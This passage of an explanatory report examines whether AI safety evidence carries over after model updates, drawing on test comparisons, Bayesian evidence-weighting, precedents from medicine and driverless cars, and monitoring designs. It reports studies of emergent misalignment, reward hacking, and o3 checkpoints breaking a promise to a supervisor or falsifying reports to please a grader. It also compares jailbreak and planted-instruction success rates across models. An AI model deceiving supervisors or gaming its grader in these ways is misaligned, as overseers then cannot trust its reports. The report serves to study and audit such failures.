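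Other research casts doubt on how large and stable the effect is. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found rates well below 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training replies explained most of the almost immediate recovery that misaligned models seemed to make after a few good examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores also shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers.

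Few providers would train a product on deliberately insecure code, but the same danger could arise by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. They also cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make harmful replies somewhat more common. The research does not show that a typical update is dangerous, but it does show that testing a fine-tuned model only on the subject of its new training would be a mistake.

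### Early and late copies of one model

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. It tests whether longer training makes a model more inclined to do what its automated grader scores highly when the developer wants something else.

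They first trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

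| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The growth was small or uncertain on some tests.

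This matters for carry-over because a model that follows its developer and one that follows its grader behave the same way whenever the two agree. An ordinary honesty test might give the same score before and after an update, even if the model's honesty now depended on what it had learned about the grader. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The document training might also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

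### Successive versions on the same safety tests

Failures attract attention, so a fair assessment also needs studies that compare versions whether or not anything went wrong. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures on small updates. It covers GPT-5.5 Instant at launch, two later updates under the same name, and the GPT-5.6 Sol model that replaced it. OpenAI tested them on difficult cases from real conversations, without its usual filters. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied with policy.

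| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 91.3 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Extremism | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Self-harm | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.2 |

Most scores moved by only a few points at a time. The largest changes came with the May update, which kept the old name, rather than with the new model. The gore score rose by 19 points in May and fell by 6 in August. OpenAI may have been fixing known weaknesses, since its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had reported significantly worse results for gore and sexual content at launch. In longer simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly lower than the June version (90.1%, down from 96.7%), although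 OpenAI saw no matching increase in harmful replies during trials with real users.

The tests also change. In the May report GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% on hate, but in the August report the same model scored 100%. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test questions change over time, so scores from different reports are not directly comparable. A board that compared scores from the two reports might think the model had become safer when it was the test that had changed.

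Outside researchers have found changes in both directions. ODCV-Bench compared nine older models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of serious violations rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. For the other seven pairs, the change in the violation rate could have been due to chance, although in three of them the newer model's violations were milder. Claude Opus had a rate close to zero in both versions.

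Results for coding agents are more encouraging. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran each combination of task and agent software four times with an old and a new model, and recorded whether the agent's safety was compromised in any run. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, 227 combinations went from compromised to safe and only seven went the other way. From Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 310 and five. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra similarly reports that the model was significantly harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to trick into giving harmful help.

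An update can make a model safer on one kind of test and less safe on another. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), text-only attacks on a newer GPT model succeeded 4% less often, but attacks that included images succeeded 18% more often. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often on Google's Gemma 3, the first of the series to accept images, than on Gemma 2. The success rate then fell from 33.7% to 12.3% with Gemma 4. That study used too few repetitions to establish a significant difference. Safety tests of a single version can also give conflicting results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that Grok 4.20 was the least safe of twelve models on two agent benchmarks and the safest on a third.

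### Average scores and individual answers

Many answers can change even when the average score barely changes. Suppose a system replies safely to 80 of 100 test prompts before an update and to 85 after it. It might have become safe on nine prompts and unsafe on four. Anyone who sends one of those four now gets an unsafe answer, even though the overall score has improved.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study answers that were right before an update and wrong afterwards. The usual measure is the negative flip rate:

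negative flip rate = right before and wrong after ÷ all right before

In the example this is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Sheng and Lu tested small open-weight models with the randomness switched off, so the changed answers were not due to random choices. On one set of programming problems, the old model in each pair had solved between 121 and 296, and the new model failed on 17 to 40 of these.

The prompt also affects how many answers flip. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When the researchers moved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5, 4.8% of judgements got worse with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Neither study measured safety, but a company that builds a product on a model faces the same problem, because the provider tests the model with its own prompts, not the company's.

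In its system cards, OpenAI checks for significant changes using McNemar's test, which ignores prompts on which both versions did equally well. If an update made no overall difference, the answer to each remaining prompt should be as likely to have improved as to have worsened. If nine answers in a set of 100 improved and four worsened, the p-value would be 0.27, so the test would find no significant change even though 13 answers had changed. OpenAI describes such results as "comparable". GPT-5.5 Instant was rated comparable to its predecessor on hate despite scoring nearly eight points lower, so the term does not necessarily mean equally safe.

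Averages near 100% can also hide large changes in the failure rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% in OpenAI's own tests of resistance to planted instructions. The score fell by only 3.5 points, but the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

### Does a small change have a small effect?

The amount of text or code that engineers change is a poor guide to the effect. Three lines were enough in Grok's case, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites experiments that produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest additions that fine-tuning can make to a model. These cases show that a small change can do great damage, but not how often it does, because companies rarely write postmortems about updates that went well. The repeated tests suggest that large losses of safety are the exception,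 at least on the subjects that testers already cover.

Changes in a model's behaviour predict more than the size of the edit does, though not reliably. Sheng and Lu measured how far an update had shifted the probabilities behind each answer. On harder maths and programming problems, this measure often helped to identify answers that would go wrong. On multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, the new model's confidence in its answer was a better guide. The study of search judgements found that minor updates within one generation can be more stable than moves between generations, so size is a rough guide, but not a good enough one to justify skipping a safety test.

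It is more useful to ask which parts of the system the earlier evidence depended on. When only a filter changes, OpenAI's tests without filters are still informative, but the perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* are not. The following judgements are tentative because most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

| Update | Earlier evidence most likely to hold | Earlier evidence to doubt |
|---|---|---|
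| New filter | Tests of the model without filters | Tests of the whole product |
| New system prompt | Tests of the model without that prompt | Tone, refusals and behaviour in hostile conversations |
| New servers or routing | Tests repeated on the live system since the change | Tests run on one platform or before the change |
| New tools or reasoning effort | Tests with the same tools and effort | Limits on what the system can do, and behaviour over long tasks |
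| New training | Repeated tests of the same behaviour | Anything nobody has retested, including subjects far from the training data |

When researchers have repeated the same tasks after new training, most safe results have held. The figures in *V³AST-Bench* imply that the older Claude Opus was safe in all four runs on 316 combinations, and that the newer one was compromised on seven of these, or 2.2%. The newer Qwen was compromised on five out of 114, or 4.4%. Those rates are low enough to make the old results useful, but four runs can easily miss a rare failure, so a provider with millions of users would still need new data to rule one out.

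## Does safety evidence from an old version count for the new one?

A provider that has updated its chatbot can count all the safety evidence from the old version, none of it, or part of it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this may be too strict. Small changes rarely ruin a reliable system, so the old record is still relevant. The driverless-taxi company Waymo comes close to counting all the old evidence, because its headline crash rates combine miles driven under many software releases.

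Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to reusing all the evidence from the old version because it can make people overconfident, and to discarding all of it because that wastes information and makes testing more expensive. Counting part of the evidence avoids both problems, but someone has to decide how much to count.

### Giving old evidence a weight

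Medical statisticians face the same decision when a trial has too few patients and they want to borrow data from an earlier one. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, covers the Bayesian methods they use. A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, which states how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is, and updates it as data arrive. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, builds the prior for the new study from the old data:

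prior(θ) ∝ L(θ)^a × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the unknown rate of harm, L(θ) is the probability of the old data if the rate is θ, and π₀ is the analyst's prior before seeing any data. The weight a ranges from 0, where the old data have no influence, to 1, where they count as fully as new data. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation that n old observations with weight a are worth about a × n new ones.

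Suppose reviewers have read 300,000 conversations with a chatbot's old version and 30,000 with its new one, and found no serious harm in either. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent conversations is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, and it is very close to 3/N. Here N is 30,000 plus 300,000 times the weight given to each old conversation.

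| Weight on old data | Conversations counted | 95% upper bound on serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 | 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 |

The data are identical in every row, so the elevenfold difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from the weight. If the provider had promised a rate below 1 in 50,000, it would need 150,000 conversations. It could claim to have kept that promise with a weight of 0.4 or more, but not with 0.3. Without the old data, it would have to review another 120,000 conversations with the new version and find no serious harm.

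Chen and colleagues describe a variant that sorts patients into groups and weights each group's old data separately, giving it more weight the more closely the group's old and new patients resemble each other. A monitoring board could likewise weight old evidence separately for each hazard. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gained a web browser, medical advice and browsing could have different weights. Insurers use a related method called credibility weighting, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars whose operating conditions change.

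### Can the data choose the weight?

The normalized power prior is meant to give old evidence more weight when the two versions behave alike and less when they differ. It treats the weight as unknown and estimates it from the data together with the harm rate.

The method responds much more strongly to disagreement between old and new results than to agreement. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) proved that if the results differ by any fixed amount, the weight on the old data shrinks to zero as both datasets grow. The weight does not rise to one even when the results match perfectly. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with two trials that compared the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection. The trials gave almost identical risk ratios,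 1.16 and 1.17, yet the distribution of the weight hardly moved from its starting point. Pawel and colleagues explain that two datasets provide only one comparison, however many patients each contains, which gives little information about how much such datasets usually differ.

With rare harms there is even less to learn from. In the chatbot example, suppose the analyst at first considers every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely, so that the average is 0.50. After two datasets without any harm, the average rises only to 0.56, and the upper bound on harm is about 1 in 45,000. A sceptic who allows weights only up to 0.2 would go from an average of 0.10 to 0.12. Even an unlimited number of harmless conversations with the new version would not bring the first analyst's average above 0.67. (These figures assume that the analyst started with no view about the harm rate.)

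A single serious failure with the new version would not be strong evidence that it is less safe, either. If both versions had the same harm rate, one failure among the 330,000 conversations would have a one in eleven chance of occurring with the new version. Two failures, both with the new version, would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The robust mixture prior takes a different approach. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, describe it as a blend of two priors, one built from the old data and one much vaguer. The analyst chooses a probability w that the old data are relevant, and the new data then change it to

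w′ = w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the old-data prior and the vague prior gave to the new data.

Suppose the analyst sets w at 0.5 and uses a vague prior that treats every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, a standard choice for proportions. Under the old-data prior, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 30,000 conversations was 91%. Under the vague prior, it was only 1 in 30,001, because most of the rates that prior allows would have produced thousands of harms. The new value, w′, is therefore 99.996%, which amounts to full pooling. It would fall below one half only if the new version had at least five serious failures in 30,000 conversations. Weru and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Lindley's paradox, in which a very vague prior pushes the weight towards the old data even though it looks cautious. With a vague prior centred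 on 1 harm in 10,000, w′ would be 78%. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that analysts can avoid the paradox by choosing w and the prior's vagueness together instead of separately.

With the same harmless data, one popular method gives the old data an average weight of 0.56, while another pools the old and new data almost completely. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that these methods work well for some sizes of difference between old and new data and badly for others. Analysts therefore have to choose a method using outside knowledge of how large the difference could be.

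A provider with many past updates could measure how much harm rates changed between successive versions and use the typical change to decide how much weight to give the latest old data. Chen and colleagues describe a method of this kind, the meta-analytic predictive prior, which treats each study as a draw from a common distribution. It would work best for minor harms that are frequent enough to measure, and it assumes that the next update resembles earlier ones. For rare and serious harms, a board would do better to fix the weight before seeing the new data and to publish the bound for several weights, including zero.

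### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and other researchers developed for safety-critical software, the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend instead of a complete prior. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to a self-driving car that has received a major software update. The old version has driven m miles without a fatal crash, and the new one n miles. The assessor wants to show that the new version's rate of fatal crashes is below a limit p, and supplies three things:

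- a confidence θ that the old version meets a stricter engineering goal, ε
- a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one
- a floor f, the lowest rate that any car could achieve, because tyres and engines sometimes fail

When φ is high enough, the worst case consists of only three possibilities, and the confidence that the new version is safe enough is G / (G + P + D), where

- G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m+n), if both versions meet the goal
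- P = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(m+n), if both are only as good as the limit
- D = (1 − φ)(1 − f)^m (1 − p)^n, if the old version was almost perfect and the new one is only as good as the limit

More miles with the old version shrink P but barely change D, because an almost perfect car would have had a clean record anyway. Only miles with the new version can reduce the doubt about the update.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the limit is the death rate of human drivers, the goal is a rate 100 times lower, and θ, the initial confidence that the old version meets the goal, is 90%. The old version needed 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. It can need more because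 the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal, but has only the new version's resemblance to the old one as grounds for trusting it. Salako and colleagues found that adding separate grounds for trusting the new version raises confidence noticeably.

The method gives similar results for the chatbot. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident from the start that the old version caused serious harm at most once in a million conversations, and now wants to show that the new one does so less than once in 50,000. With the same 330,000 harmless conversations, the assessor can be 99% confident of this if φ is 0.99, 91% if φ is 0.9 and 82% if φ is 0.8. If φ is 0.9, the provider would need about 62,000 harmless conversations with the new version, instead of 30,000, to reach 95%.

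The choice of φ therefore matters about as much as the choice of weight, but is easier to justify. Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that can support it. If engineers removed known faults, the assessor can check how often such fixes have made similar systems worse. If they added an independent safety monitor that can only trigger a safe shutdown, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Better development methods are weaker evidence, because a good process can occasionally produce a bad system.

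*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using what is known about the old system's reliability as the prior for a replacement, even one that is certainly no worse, is too optimistic once testing begins. A terrible system soon fails a test, but a mediocre one can pass many, so a replacement that is mediocre where the old system was terrible is better but harder to catch. Once the old version's clean record is very long, extending it can also increase the miles the new version needs, because the worst case to rule out becomes an excellent old version followed by a poor new one.

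Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show that old evidence may be worth little even under favourable assumptions. In their example, the car stays the same and only the season changes, from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. Under their method, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

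All these calculations assume that each mile or conversation has the same independent chance of failure. That is a rough approximation for a chatbot, because users share successful attacks with one another.

Providers can also limit how much confidence they need at any one time. A new type of airliner might make about a thousand test flights before certification, far too few to show that it will be safe over tens of millions of flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that the test flights can still justify six months of service with a small fleet, and that a safe record over those months then justifies the next six with a larger fleet. A chatbot provider could likewise release a new version to a small share of users first. But the aircraft's record accumulates because the type stays the same, whereas the five companies that The Future Society studied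 published an update every two and a half weeks on average.

### Biological drugs after a manufacturing change

Living cells produce biological drugs such as antibodies and vaccines, and a change to the manufacturing process can alter the product. Manufacturers still make such changes often, usually without repeating their clinical trials. *ICH Q5E* (2006), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition of an international guideline, sets out how to compare the product before and after a change. According to EMA (2007), the comparison begins with studies of the product's quality and adds animal or human studies where necessary.

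The quality studies cover properties such as structure, purity and biological activity. If the two products are highly similar, and experts know enough about the drug to conclude that the remaining differences will not affect patients, all the earlier clinical evidence still counts. If doubt remains, the manufacturer must collect more data. The comparison determines whether the earlier evidence counts, rather than how much weight it gets, and it depends on laboratory measurements that predict what happens in patients.

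Those measurements can miss rare harms. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a drug for anaemia, replaced one of its stabilising ingredients. Over the next few years about 200 patients, most of them with kidney disease, developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Researchers still disagree about the exact cause. Nobody detected the problem beforehand because it affected so few of the people who took the drug.

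### New influenza strains every year

The World Health Organization recommends strains for each season's influenza vaccine, and manufacturers make it using an established process. Regulators do not require a new trial to show that each season's vaccine prevents illness, because there would be no time to run one before winter.

This is justified because the vaccine's mechanism is well understood and the level of antibodies in the blood serves as a proxy for protection. The vaccine trains the immune system to recognise proteins on the surface of the virus, and only the strain supplying those proteins changes. On a standard test, an antibody level of 1:40 corresponds to about a 50% lower risk of infection in adults. The proxy is imperfect, and protection varies considerably from year to year, partly because the circulating virus may not match the vaccine.

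Safety evidence has usually carried over well, but not always. In April 2010 Australian authorities suspended seasonal influenza vaccination for children under five because one manufacturer's vaccine was causing fever convulsions in several of every thousand young children who received it. Investigators traced the problem to how the manufacturer's well-established production process handled that year's new strains. The European Union used to require a trial of each year's vaccine with about 50 people in each of two age groups, too few to detect a risk of this size. In the mid-2010s it dropped those trials and asked for closer safety monitoring at the start of each season instead.

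### Self-driving miles from many software releases

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for AI products, because companies repeatedly update their software while the cars are in service. Waymo (2026) found that over more than 170 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers under the same conditions. EVWire reported a later update covering more than 220 million miles. Waymo breaks down its results by city but not by software release.

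Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a software change can undermine the evidence from miles driven before it, and that Waymo's mileage is too small to establish a death rate. The arithmetic supports the second point. According to a RAND Corporation study discussed by Zhao and colleagues, a car needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. At more than four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have passed that total by about July 2026, but a single release used for six weeks would have covered only about 24 million.

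The steady results are a reasonable reply to the first point. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with injuries than among human drivers. The figure for 170 million miles is 82%, and the early miles make up only 4% of that total. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that performance stayed robust while its operating environment changed substantially. In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, Waymo's cars drove 5.4 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. The Atlanta result is encouraging but weak evidence, because even a fleet of average human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes.

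Averages can still hide a bad release. If one six-week release had doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction over 170 million miles would have fallen only from 82% to just under 80%. Averages can also hide large differences between cities. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes overall, but 76% fewer in Phoenix and only 35% fewer in San Francisco.

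Waymo could test each release separately for the more common harms. Its published figures imply about three injury crashes a week, or 17 in six weeks, so a doubling to 34 would be obvious. But they imply only one serious-injury crash every three or four months, so even a release that was twice as dangerous would have a 40% to 50% chance of having none in six weeks. For those crashes, the company has to pool releases or assume that a release with fewer minor crashes also has fewer serious ones.

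Zhao and colleagues consider another reason for pooling evidence across versions. A self-driving car may have a separate safety system, built without machine learning, that brings it to a safe stop when something goes wrong. If that system stays the same and prevents most accidents, the accident rate might stay roughly constant even when the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new learned part can make different mistakes, including some the safety system was not designed to catch.

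### Which AI updates have a comparable justification?

In these precedents, people rely on old evidence because they understand how the change works, because they have a measure that predicts the harm, or because something limits what the change can affect. One of these reasons also applies to some AI updates.

When a provider moves a model to new servers without changing its weights, the model should give nearly the same replies because it performs the same calculations. Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 show that this expectation can fail, so the provider should repeat some of its tests on the live system. If the results match the earlier ones, there is a good case for counting the old evidence almost in full.

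Adding a filter that can only block replies is a bounded change, much like adding the independent safety monitor that Salako and colleagues describe. Given the same requests, the new version cannot let through a harmful reply that the old one would have stopped. This argument is weaker for the product as a whole, because users may rephrase blocked requests, and blocking can itself cause harm when someone needs urgent medical advice. The argument also does not apply if the provider loosens another filter at the same time.

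Limits that ordinary software enforces can protect users even when the model's weights change. If an agent has no access to a company's payment system, a new model can't make payments through that system either. Evidence that such a limit works can carry over to a new model if the limit and the system around it stay the same, but a more capable model may find ways around the limit that earlier models never tried.

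New weights are the hardest case. Nobody understands language models well enough to predict from the training changes alone which behaviours will shift, and the effects can extend beyond the subject of the new training. Providers therefore rely on test scores, which are useful only if they predict harm in real use. A provider could check this by comparing changes in scores across past updates with changes in the harm that users experienced. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 contains one such comparison, for conversations about self-harm, and the changes did not match. One mismatch does not discredit the test, and providers publish too little such data for outsiders to judge how well the scores predict harm.

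Until providers publish more, it is hard to justify giving much weight to old evidence about rare harms after a model has had new training. The same caution should apply to the EU's rules for "similarly safe" models, which let providers rely partly on earlier assessments. A provider can still use the old record to decide where to look first, and to estimate common harms that it can quickly check against new data. For serious harms, it should base its published bound on data from the new version alone. If it also publishes a pooled figure, it should put that figure beside the bound and state how much weight the old evidence received.

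## Should monitoring start again after an update?

Whether monitoring should start again after an update depends on the claim it is meant to check. If a provider promises that its chatbot will cause serious harm in no more than 1 in 200,000 conversations, the promise covers the service, whichever version people use, so a count of harms can continue through every update. A board deciding whether to keep the newest version in use needs evidence about that version, so it also needs a count that begins on the day of the update.

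### Three designs compared

Suppose the provider updates its chatbot every two weeks, or 26 times a year, and reviewers read 20,000 conversations with each version. At the accepted rate of 1 in 200,000, the year's 520,000 conversations would contain 2.6 serious harms on average. A continuous count adds up the harms from all versions and raises an alarm at the sixth. A service with exactly the accepted rate would reach six by chance in about 5% of years.

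A reset count starts from zero with each version. An acceptable version would cause only 0.1 harms on average, and the third harm triggers the alarm. The remaining design runs both counts at the same time.

If every version causes harm once in 50,000 conversations, four times the accepted rate, the year's total averages 10.4 harms and the continuous count has about a 95% chance of reaching six. Each version averages 0.4 harms, so the reset count has only a 0.8% chance of reaching three before the next update, and about a 19% chance of doing so at least once in the year.

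The result changes if the first 25 versions are acceptable and the last one causes harm once in 5,000 conversations. That version causes four harms on average, and the reset count detects it about 76% of the time. The continuous count averages 2.5 harms at the start of the final fortnight and reaches six about 63% of the time.

| Design | False alarm within the year | Detects harm at 1 in 50,000 in every version | Detects harm at 1 in 5,000 in the last version only |
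|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous count, alarm at 6 | 4.9% | 95% | 63% |
| Reset count, alarm at 3 | 0.4% | 19% | 76% |
| Reset count, alarm at 2 | 11% | 81% | 91% |
| Continuous (6) and reset (3) in parallel | 5.1% | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that conversations are independent and that reviewers recognise every harm. The reset count does badly in the first case partly because its alarm threshold must be a whole number of harms. A threshold of three produces less than a tenth of the false alarms allowed for the continuous count, and a threshold of two produces more than twice the allowed number. Running the counts in parallel raises the false alarm rate by only 0.2 percentage points and works well in both cases, so it is the best of these designs unless the provider knows which kind of failure to expect.

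Both counts are slow. At a rate of 1 harm per 50,000 conversations, the continuous count takes 15 versions on average, or about 30 weeks, to record six harms. A count that resets with each version has an 80% chance of detecting a bad version only if that version causes at least 1 harm per 4,700 conversations or so.

The continuous count can also trigger an alarm while the wrong version is in use. If the bad version came first instead of last, the count would have only a 21% chance of reaching six while that version was in use. Later versions might then add the last harm or two, and reviewers might blame them instead. Reviewers should therefore record which version produced each harm.

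Anthropic had trouble recognizing the effects of three faulty changes to Claude Code in 2026. It says each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, its engineers struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Counting complaints separately for users with and without each change might have revealed the pattern sooner.

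### What a reset does to the error budget

A full reset also renews the error budget. If each of 26 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year is

1 − 0.95²⁶ = 74%

To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole year at 5%, each version's test could have only about a 0.2% chance of one. The 74% applies to common events such as complaints or refusals, for which a test can be set to a false-alarm chance of almost exactly 5%. For harms as rare as those in the example, no alarm level gives a chance of exactly 5%, and the closest level below 5% produces the 11% in the table.

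Resets also create a bad incentive. A provider with a continuous count of five could release a minor update and return to zero. Even a provider that didn't intend to hide anything would get a clean record every two weeks if it updated that often. The count for the service should therefore continue through ordinary updates.

Restarting the count makes sense after investigators have explained an alarm and the provider has fixed the cause, since the count would otherwise stay above its limit for the rest of the year. When an update adds a new hazard, such as one from web browsing, the board can start a separate count for it and continue the existing ones.

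### CUSUM charts

A continuous count lets good versions build up credit for bad ones. If the first 25 versions in the example caused no harm at all, the last would have to cause six harms by itself to raise the alarm. The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, avoids this. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. After each observation, the monitor calculates

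new score = max(0, old score + evidence)

The evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the observation would be at the unacceptable rate than at the accepted one. For rates of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 200,000, each harm adds 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and each harmless conversation subtracts 0.000015. A version with 20,000 harmless conversations subtracts 0.3. The score can't fall below zero, so a long clean record doesn't offset later harms. The effect of a single harm disappears after about 92,000 harmless conversations, or slightly less than five versions.

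With a limit of 4, the chart would raise an alarm after three harms in quick succession or four within about five versions. Analysts usually choose the limit by simulating how often an acceptable service would reach it. They also choose the size of increase to look for, and a chart designed to detect a fourfold rise responds more slowly to a fortyfold rise than a chart designed to detect a fortyfold rise.

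The CUSUM score equals the strongest evidence of a change over all possible starting dates. The chart is therefore useful for silent updates, because it can be used without knowing when the change happened. But considering so many starting dates makes it more likely that a run of results will look alarming by chance, so the chart needs stronger evidence than a test that begins on a known date.

Statisticians have already used such charts on medical models that change. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes one, developed with FDA researchers, that checks whether the risk a model predicts still matches what happens to patients. Every version must meet this requirement, so the chart does not have to restart when the model changes. The method recalculates the alarm limit as data arrive because nobody knows the model's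 initial accuracy exactly.

In a test on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model stayed fixed, whereas a continually retrained model adapted and remained accurate.

Two warnings from Feng and colleagues also apply to chatbots. In medicine, a good prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts, because doctors treat the patients the model flags. A chatbot's filter has a similar effect, since it removes some of the harms reviewers would otherwise count. Feng and colleagues also keep the data for retraining separate from the data for monitoring. A provider that trains its next version on the conversations its reviewers flagged should therefore test that version on different ones.

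### Tests that remain valid at every look

A stopping boundary from a clinical trial needs a planned end, but an always-valid test doesn't because its limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks the data and however long monitoring lasts. Many such tests use an e-process, which measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler.

The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the service is acceptable. If the claim is true, the betting rules keep the gambler's expected wealth at or below 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A monitor who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

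In the chatbot example, each harm multiplies the gambler's wealth by 4, and each harmless version multiplies it by 0.74. The wealth reaches 20 if there are three harms in the first 77,000 conversations, five in the first 262,000 or eight within the year. When every version causes harm once in 50,000 conversations, this test detects the excess within the year about 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the continuous count, but its 5% limit also covers every later year. When only the last version is bad, the test catches it about a third of the time, because the gambler has lost nearly everything during the good versions.

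A board that meets once a month may not need always-valid tests. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* distinguishes methods that suit data arriving in batches from those that suit real-time data. Spotify uses alpha spending, the method used in trials to divide up the error budget, while Uber and Netflix have used always-valid tests.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) adapts e-processes to detect changes at unknown dates. The method starts a new gambler at every time step and adds up their wealth. Recent gamblers have not lost money during the good years, so their wealth can grow quickly when something goes wrong. The guarantee is weaker than before, because new gamblers keep starting and a false alarm will eventually happen. If the monitor sets the limit at 520, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 520 steps, or 20 years of fortnightly checks.

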